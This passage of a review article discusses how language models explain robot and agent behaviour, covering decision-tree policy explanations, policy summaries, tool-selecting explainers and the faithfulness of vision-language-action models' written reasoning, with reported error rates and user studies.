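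The type of explanation significantly affected how well participants identified failures (p = 0.0002) and solutions (p = 0.027). Das and her co-authors conclude that the generated explanations were as effective as the scripted ones, but with 12 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two types. The study also predates language-model narrators, which vary their wording more and can introduce different errors.

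### Faithfulness

A template can only use what the map and log contain, so if someone has labelled the wrong point "kitchen", CoBot will report passing a kitchen it never went near. A language model can repeat such errors, but it can also add details that are not in the record, because it generates words that are plausible in context. If most late robots in its training text were stuck in traffic, it might give traffic as the reason for a delay in an office corridor.

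Errors can also arise before the model writes the narration. RONAR's published summary of a room places the stool to the right of the coffee table and the coffee table to the right of the stool, so no narration based on it can be right about both. In H²-EMV, when the robot misidentifies an object at a low level, the error can spread to higher-level summaries, where a reader no longer sees the observation it came from.

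On the ARMAR-7 recordings, 47% of H-EMV's answers were not even partly correct. That figure includes cases in which the model found the wrong episode or gave no answer, so it doesn't measure how often the model invented facts. For someone who relies on the robot, an invented answer is quite different from no answer. An office worker who hears that the robot doesn't know why it was late can ask somebody else, but if it gives her a false reason, she will probably believe it.

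One safeguard is to limit what the language model receives. In Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues' system, the conventional program selects the facts, and the model's instructions are to keep their meaning while making the text shorter and easier. To check this, the researchers counted the words in the two texts and calculated the *cosine similarity* of the counts:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

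A and B are lists of word counts that exclude very common words. The result is 1 if the words occur in the same proportions and 0 if the texts have no words in common. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, which the researchers interpret as high semantic fidelity.

However, the measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" score 1 even though they contradict each other. The scores show that the model kept much of the vocabulary, but not that it kept the facts. The program already has the selected facts in structured form, so it could check each number and comparison in the rewritten text against them.

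Plewnia and Asfour give rules a larger role in *Combining Episodic Memory and LLMs for the Verbalization of Robot Experiences* (2025). Their hybrid system uses rules to search the robot's memory, and a language model to match the user's freely worded question to a query and generate templates for the answer. According to Bärmann and colleagues, this approach uses fewer tokens and keeps accuracy high.

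## Language models that explain policies

RONAR and H²-EMV describe what a robot did, so they need only a record of its runs. To explain a controller, a language model also needs information about how the controller chooses its actions. If the controller is hand-written code, the model can read the program. If it is a neural network, there is no readable program, and without further help the model tends to describe what a sensible robot would do instead of explaining how the network chooses actions.

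*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) copies a controller's behaviour into a form that a language model, GPT-4, can read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* continues this work with more environments and a new user study.

### From behaviour to text

The method has three steps:

1. A program trains a *decision tree* to imitate the controller. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which leads to another test or to an action. This step happens once for each controller.
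2. When someone wants an explanation of an action, the program follows the tree from the top to that action and lists the tests it passes. This list is the *decision path*.
3. Templates turn the path into short sentences. The program puts them into a prompt with the action, a description of the environment, instructions for reading the path, and three explanations that a human expert wrote as examples. GPT-4 then writes the new explanation.

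For example, a tree for the inspection robot could first test whether anything is within reach. If not, the robot waits. If so, the tree tests whether the feed is on, and the robot inspects the part if it is on and waits if it is off. These two tests fit all five situations in the robot's log. When the feed is on but the part is too far away, the path through the tree has only one step, so GPT-4 would probably write that the robot is waiting because the part is out of reach.

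A tree that tests the feed first fits the log equally well. But when the feed is off and nothing is within reach, it gives the feed as the reason for waiting, while the other tree gives the distance. Both trees also predict that the robot will inspect a worker's hand when the feed is on, as does the shorter answer from Hayes and Shah's method.

To train the tree, the program minimises its average disagreement with the controller:

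π̂ = arg min E[L(s, a, π)]

Here a is the controller's action in state s, and L is the penalty if the tree π outputs a different action. The training method, DAgger, includes states that the tree reaches on its own, because a small mistake can lead to states the controller never reaches. Zhang and colleagues say their method uses only observed states and actions, but DAgger normally has to query the controller for its action in the new states, which is impossible with only a finished log. Their shorter first version, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), trained the tree only on recorded runs.

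The finished trees chose the same action as the controller in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the behaviour. When a tree and the controller choose different actions, the program gives no explanation. This prevents some wrong explanations, but an explanation can still be wrong if the tree chose the same action for a different reason.

GPT-4 also has to select the parts of a path that matter. In one of the expert's examples, the path for an engineer moving east lists 32 conditions, such as the engineer not being in room (3, 0). The expert's explanation cites only one of them, the rubble in room (2, 2).

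### Search and rescue

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses a simulated building with 20 rooms as its test environment. An engineer removes rubble, and a medic rescues victims, who may be hidden under it. The two agents follow one of three behaviours. In *Explore*, they visit every room before going back to clear rubble and rescue people. In *Exploit*, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. In *Fixed*, they ignore both and move in a set pattern. In the accuracy tests, the agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the correct explanation.

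GPT-4 explained the agents' actions under three conditions. It received the decision path, or a sample of recorded states and actions, or only the current situation. The researchers then checked by hand whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy. Each percentage covers 20 explanations:

| Behaviour | Situation | Decision path | Recorded examples | Current situation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
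| Exploit | Goal several moves away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Exploit | Goal one move away | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Exploit | Ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore | Goal several moves away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Explore | Goal one move away | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Explore | Ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | Any | 80% | 5% | 0% |

A situation is ambiguous if the agent's current move fits both Explore and Exploit. When GPT-4 was not given a path in such situations, it explained the move as an attempt to clear rubble or rescue people immediately. This was right for Exploit and always wrong for Explore. The correct Exploit explanations therefore show little about whether GPT-4 understood the agent, since it would probably have written much the same about any agent.

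The decision path largely fixed this problem, but two things favoured it in the test. The three examples in the prompt covered every behaviour, so GPT-4 had already been given an explanation of each strategy it had to identify. The recorded examples were also limited, because only five fitted into GPT-4's prompt in the first version, whereas current models accept much longer prompts.

The path was less helpful for identifying where an agent was going. For Explore agents with a distant goal, only 25% of the explanations based on the path named the right goal, so a listener could correctly learn that the engineer was exploring but still expect it in the wrong room. When the goal was one move away, 70% named it correctly, compared with 95% of explanations based on the recorded examples and 90% of those based on the current situation alone.

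GPT-4 also used its explanations to predict each agent's next action. When given the path, it was right 80% to 95% of the time in most situations, but only 40% of the time for Fixed agents and for Exploit agents that were about to reach their goal. A path contains only the tests behind the current action, which may have little to do with the next one. For Fixed agents, GPT-4 predicted better from the recorded examples (65%) because they showed the agents moving north and south, although it never identified the reason.

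### How often the text was false

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 included false facts or reasoning. When GPT-4 was given the decision path, the rate in explanations was between 0% and 15%, depending on the situation, and averaged about 9%. When it was given only the current situation, the rate was between 12% and 60% and averaged 32%. In predictions of the next action, the rate averaged 13% with the decision path and 32% without it.

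GPT-4 sometimes made more errors when given recorded examples of the behaviour than when given no information about it. For Fixed agents, the error rate was 57% with examples, 30% with no information and 5% with the path. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 made more cautious claims without examples, which reduced errors but also made the explanations less useful.

An error rate of 9% is a large improvement on 32%, but a co-worker who hears ten explanations a day will still hear a false one on most days.

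### Preference and prediction

In the first version's study, 32 people compared pairs of explanations of ten actions. They preferred GPT-4's text to a template that only listed the path, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. In the longer study, 40 people gave 1,106 answers, with similar results. They also preferred explanations from the path to those from recorded examples, half of which contained false statements. Participants could see what the agent did next, so they had some way to check each text, but false statements made no significant difference to their choices.

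The 2025 study also tested understanding by having 29 participants predict an agent's next move, read an explanation and predict again. They were significantly more accurate with explanations from the decision path than with no explanation, recorded examples or the bare template. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* gives odds ratios between 4 and 18 for these three comparisons, but its main text and appendix assign them to different comparisons, so the size of each effect is unclear. Accuracy with human explanations was not significantly different from accuracy with decision-path explanations, but only 16 pairs of predictions differed, too few to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good.

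Participants favoured the explanations from the path less this time. They preferred the human explanations and had no clear preference between the path and recorded examples. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also could not reliably identify false statements, even though the researchers had asked them to look for errors.

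*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) cites a user study of another type of controller, the behaviour tree, that found the opposite preference. The system gave a language model a robot's behaviour tree, and people found the resulting explanations less understandable and trustworthy than templated ones. The quality of the templates may account for some of the difference between the studies, since it is easy to improve on a template that lists rooms the engineer is not in.

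People could also ask GPT-4 follow-up questions. Ten participants each chatted with it about several of the agent's actions and rated whether the chats helped. They rated the chats as helpful when the agent was exploring, which they had not expected it to do, but not when it went straight for rubble or victims. The ratings did not measure whether GPT-4's replies were true.

In one published chat, the user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 suggests that the victim was missing from the observation or was not part of the medic's decision. According to the prompt, the path contains the features the agent looks at, but it actually contains the features the tree tests, and the controller may use others. For the same reason, Hayes and Shah's system cannot tell the feed signal from a lamp that lights up with it.

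### Summaries of a whole policy

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, summarised an agent's policy without a decision tree. They ran the agent through 50 episodes of a simple grid game, and a rule-based program described every observation and action in words. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote ten summaries of the policy from the whole log of these descriptions. The program converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and selected the one fifth-closest to the average, because the closest summaries tended to be too general and those further away too specific.

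Three of the seven agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see everything in front of it, another only a 3×3 area, and the third acted at random. GPT-4 Turbo described the random agent's behaviour as unstructured. This is encouraging because the model could easily have invented a purpose for each action.

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents, each about two minutes long, and wrote their own summaries. Three described the two agents trained to unlock the door, and the other three described the four agents with other tasks. The generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points (*recall*), and the students accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries (*precision*), with half credit for partial matches. For example, they rejected the point that an agent frequently checks for walls. Precision could be too high because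 the students might have accepted ready-made statements that sounded plausible, or too low if they rejected correct statements about behavior that did not appear in the video.

In a larger study, 192 participants rated the text summaries higher than a video of selected moments on every measure, and 75.5% considered the text better for understanding the agent. But they were no better with the text at matching a summary to the right agent. For the agent with limited vision, they were significantly more confident with the text but not significantly more accurate. The confidence figure for the faulty robot had a similar effect.

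### Choosing a tool for each question

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, applied language models to a neural network that controls the pumps of a four-tank water system. It is not a robot, but explaining its policy raises the same problem. GPT-4.1 interprets a freely worded question and selects an analysis program, then describes the result:

| What the user wants to know | What the program does |
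|---|---|
| Which measurements mattered for an action | Estimates how much each one contributed to the network's output |
| What the controller expects to gain | Simulates the future and divides the expected reward by objective and time |
| What would have happened otherwise | Simulates an alternative and compares the results |

The alternative can be a different action or a general description such as "more conservative". For the latter, the program adjusts the sequence of actions with a factor α:

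new action(t) = new action(t − 1) + α · (old action(t) − new action(t − 1))

If a pump is at 2 volts and the controller would raise it to 3, α = 0.3 gives 2.3 volts. The user can also ask about a different controller, such as one that only switches a pump on and off. One language model then writes the code, another checks it, and a third helps correct errors.

Simulating the alternative action answers "why not" questions better than finding a similar state in a log, because it shows what that action would have led to. However, the simulations require a model of the tanks, and estimating what mattered requires access to the network, so a co-worker who has only a recording of the robot can do neither.

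Kim and colleagues tested the system with 90 questions of their own. GPT-4.1 selected the right tool for 96.6% of them without examples and 97.5% with a few, while the smallest model managed 85.0% and 88.7%. Questions from people who do not know which tools exist would probably be harder. The percentages do not measure whether the final explanations were true. The researchers assessed the explanations by discussing selected examples, and did not measure an error rate or run a user study.

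### Robots that report their own reasons

In the systems above, a language model explains a separate controller. Some *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, write out their own reasoning before they act. Generating this text doesn't require building a decision tree, but the text may not describe what produces the movement.

*Do What You Say* (2025) treats a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome as a failure of faithfulness, such as when a robot writes that it will pick up the cup and then reaches for the bowl. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which the text has to reflect the process that produces the action. It separates this from whether the reasoning improves the robot's performance, which it notes is what training methods have mostly aimed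 for. A robot might therefore perform better after writing text that does not explain its actions.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested whether the plain-text reasoning written by the robot model DeepThinkVLA affects its movements. The researchers swapped object names in the instructions, which made the robot fail more often in simulation. They then kept the altered instructions but replaced the robot's reasoning with the text it had written for the original ones. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, which shows that the written reasoning influences what the robot does.

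*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that DeepThinkVLA's actions were sensitive to the objects named in its reasoning, but not to location words or the order of the steps. If the robot writes that it will first open the drawer and then put the bowl on the left, a reader trying to predict its actions can rely on "drawer" and "bowl" more than on "first" or "left".

Even a robot's explanation that it acted because someone asked it to may be false. *LangForce* (2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model that succeeded in 47.8% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 44.6% for a version that never received the instruction. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the images were usually enough to identify the task. The first version may have followed its instructions, but its success does not show that it did.

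Other VLA models are "explainable" in a different sense, in that they make predictions. *LM-X* (2026) describes a model that predicts its progress, its actions up to the next event and the reliability of its commands. In *AWM-VLA*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to anticipate later observations. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) distinguishes explainability, which includes why a robot acts, from transparency, which mostly covers what it does and how. The predictions of the first two models seem closer to transparency, since a co-worker would still have to work out why the robot acts.

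These results cover VLA models' reports about themselves, so they do not show how well an outside explainer would do. Zhang and colleagues' decision tree cannot take camera images as input. Admoni and colleagues tested their summariser only on grid games, though they suggest that object detectors or image-captioning models could describe real scenes for it.

### What changed since 2017

Hayes and Shah's system built a graph of observed behaviour and answered questions with short formulas made of predicates. The language-model systems handle its main features in different ways:

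| Feature of the 2017 method | Current systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model of behaviour | Some keep it, others drop it | Zhang and colleagues use a tree; Admoni and colleagues use only a log |
| Fixed vocabulary | Kept for the input, dropped for the answer | Zhang and colleagues |
| Answers about state regions | Replaced by single moments or whole policies | Zhang and colleagues; Admoni and colleagues |
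| Count of overstatement and understatement | Replaced by human judgements of samples | Admoni and colleagues |
| Refusal when the answer is too long | Dropped, with refusals for other reasons | *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*; Kim and colleagues |
| Fixed types of question | Replaced by free wording | Kim and colleagues |

An explicit model is still useful because it gives the language model something specific to explain, and researchers can check it separately. If a tree chooses the wrong action in 17% of cases, they can find this out before GPT-4 writes an explanation. If the controller's policy is already readable, no copy is necessary. In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o receives a farm robot's policy, the files that define its task, and a question such as "What is your next action and why?"

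The vocabulary has become much freer. GPT-4 can write that an agent "prioritises exploration", although the templates state only separate facts, such as whether a room has been explored or contains rubble. A program could check every phrase in Hayes and Shah's system because each was tied to a test, but there is no such test for "prioritises exploration". Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which translates users' questions into logical statements consistent with the model behind the robot's decisions.

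The most useful addition would be an answer to "When do you inspect the part?" Zhang and colleagues explain one action at a time, and Kim and colleagues leave explanations of whole policies for future work. Admoni and colleagues explain the whole policy but leave answering questions about it for future work. A decision tree already contains the necessary information. A program could collect every path that ends in "inspect" and join them with "or", producing a formula in disjunctive normal form, like Hayes and Shah's. The formula would probably need shortening, and a language model could then put it into words.

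Precision and recall are closely related to the 2017 error counts. With C again for the states that a description covers and T for those in which the robot takes the action:

precision = |C ∩ T| / |C| = 1 − overstatement / |C|

recall = |C ∩ T| / |T| = 1 − understatement / |T|

In the earlier example with 40 identical-looking states, the robot inspects in 30 and the description covers all 40, so the description has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1. A program can calculate both figures for every answer. Admoni and colleagues had to ask experts, who judged points in a summary rather than states. The resulting percentages measure the quality of a few summaries, and a co-worker cannot use them to tell whether the answer she has just received is inaccurate.

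Systems that use language models refuse to explain for different reasons than earlier systems did. Zhang and colleagues' program withholds an explanation if the tree and the controller disagree, which would happen in about 22% of cases in the Pacman game and 25% in another test environment from 2025. TalkToAgent returns an error if no tool fits the question. Its prompt also limits the length of the answer, so the language model has to shorten a long explanation, whereas Hayes and Shah's system would have declined to give one. The listener can use the shortened explanation but does not find out what was left out.

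The clearest improvement is that people can ask questions more freely. However, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* notes that a language model can answer only from the information it has. For example, if the log omits the battery level, rewording a question about it will not help.

None of the user studies by Zhang, Admoni and their colleagues included Hayes and Shah's method. Participants' least favourite template was an unshortened list of conditions, which Hayes and Shah had used minimisation to avoid. It is therefore still unclear whether people would understand a controller better from a language model's explanation than from a short, accurate formula in plain words.
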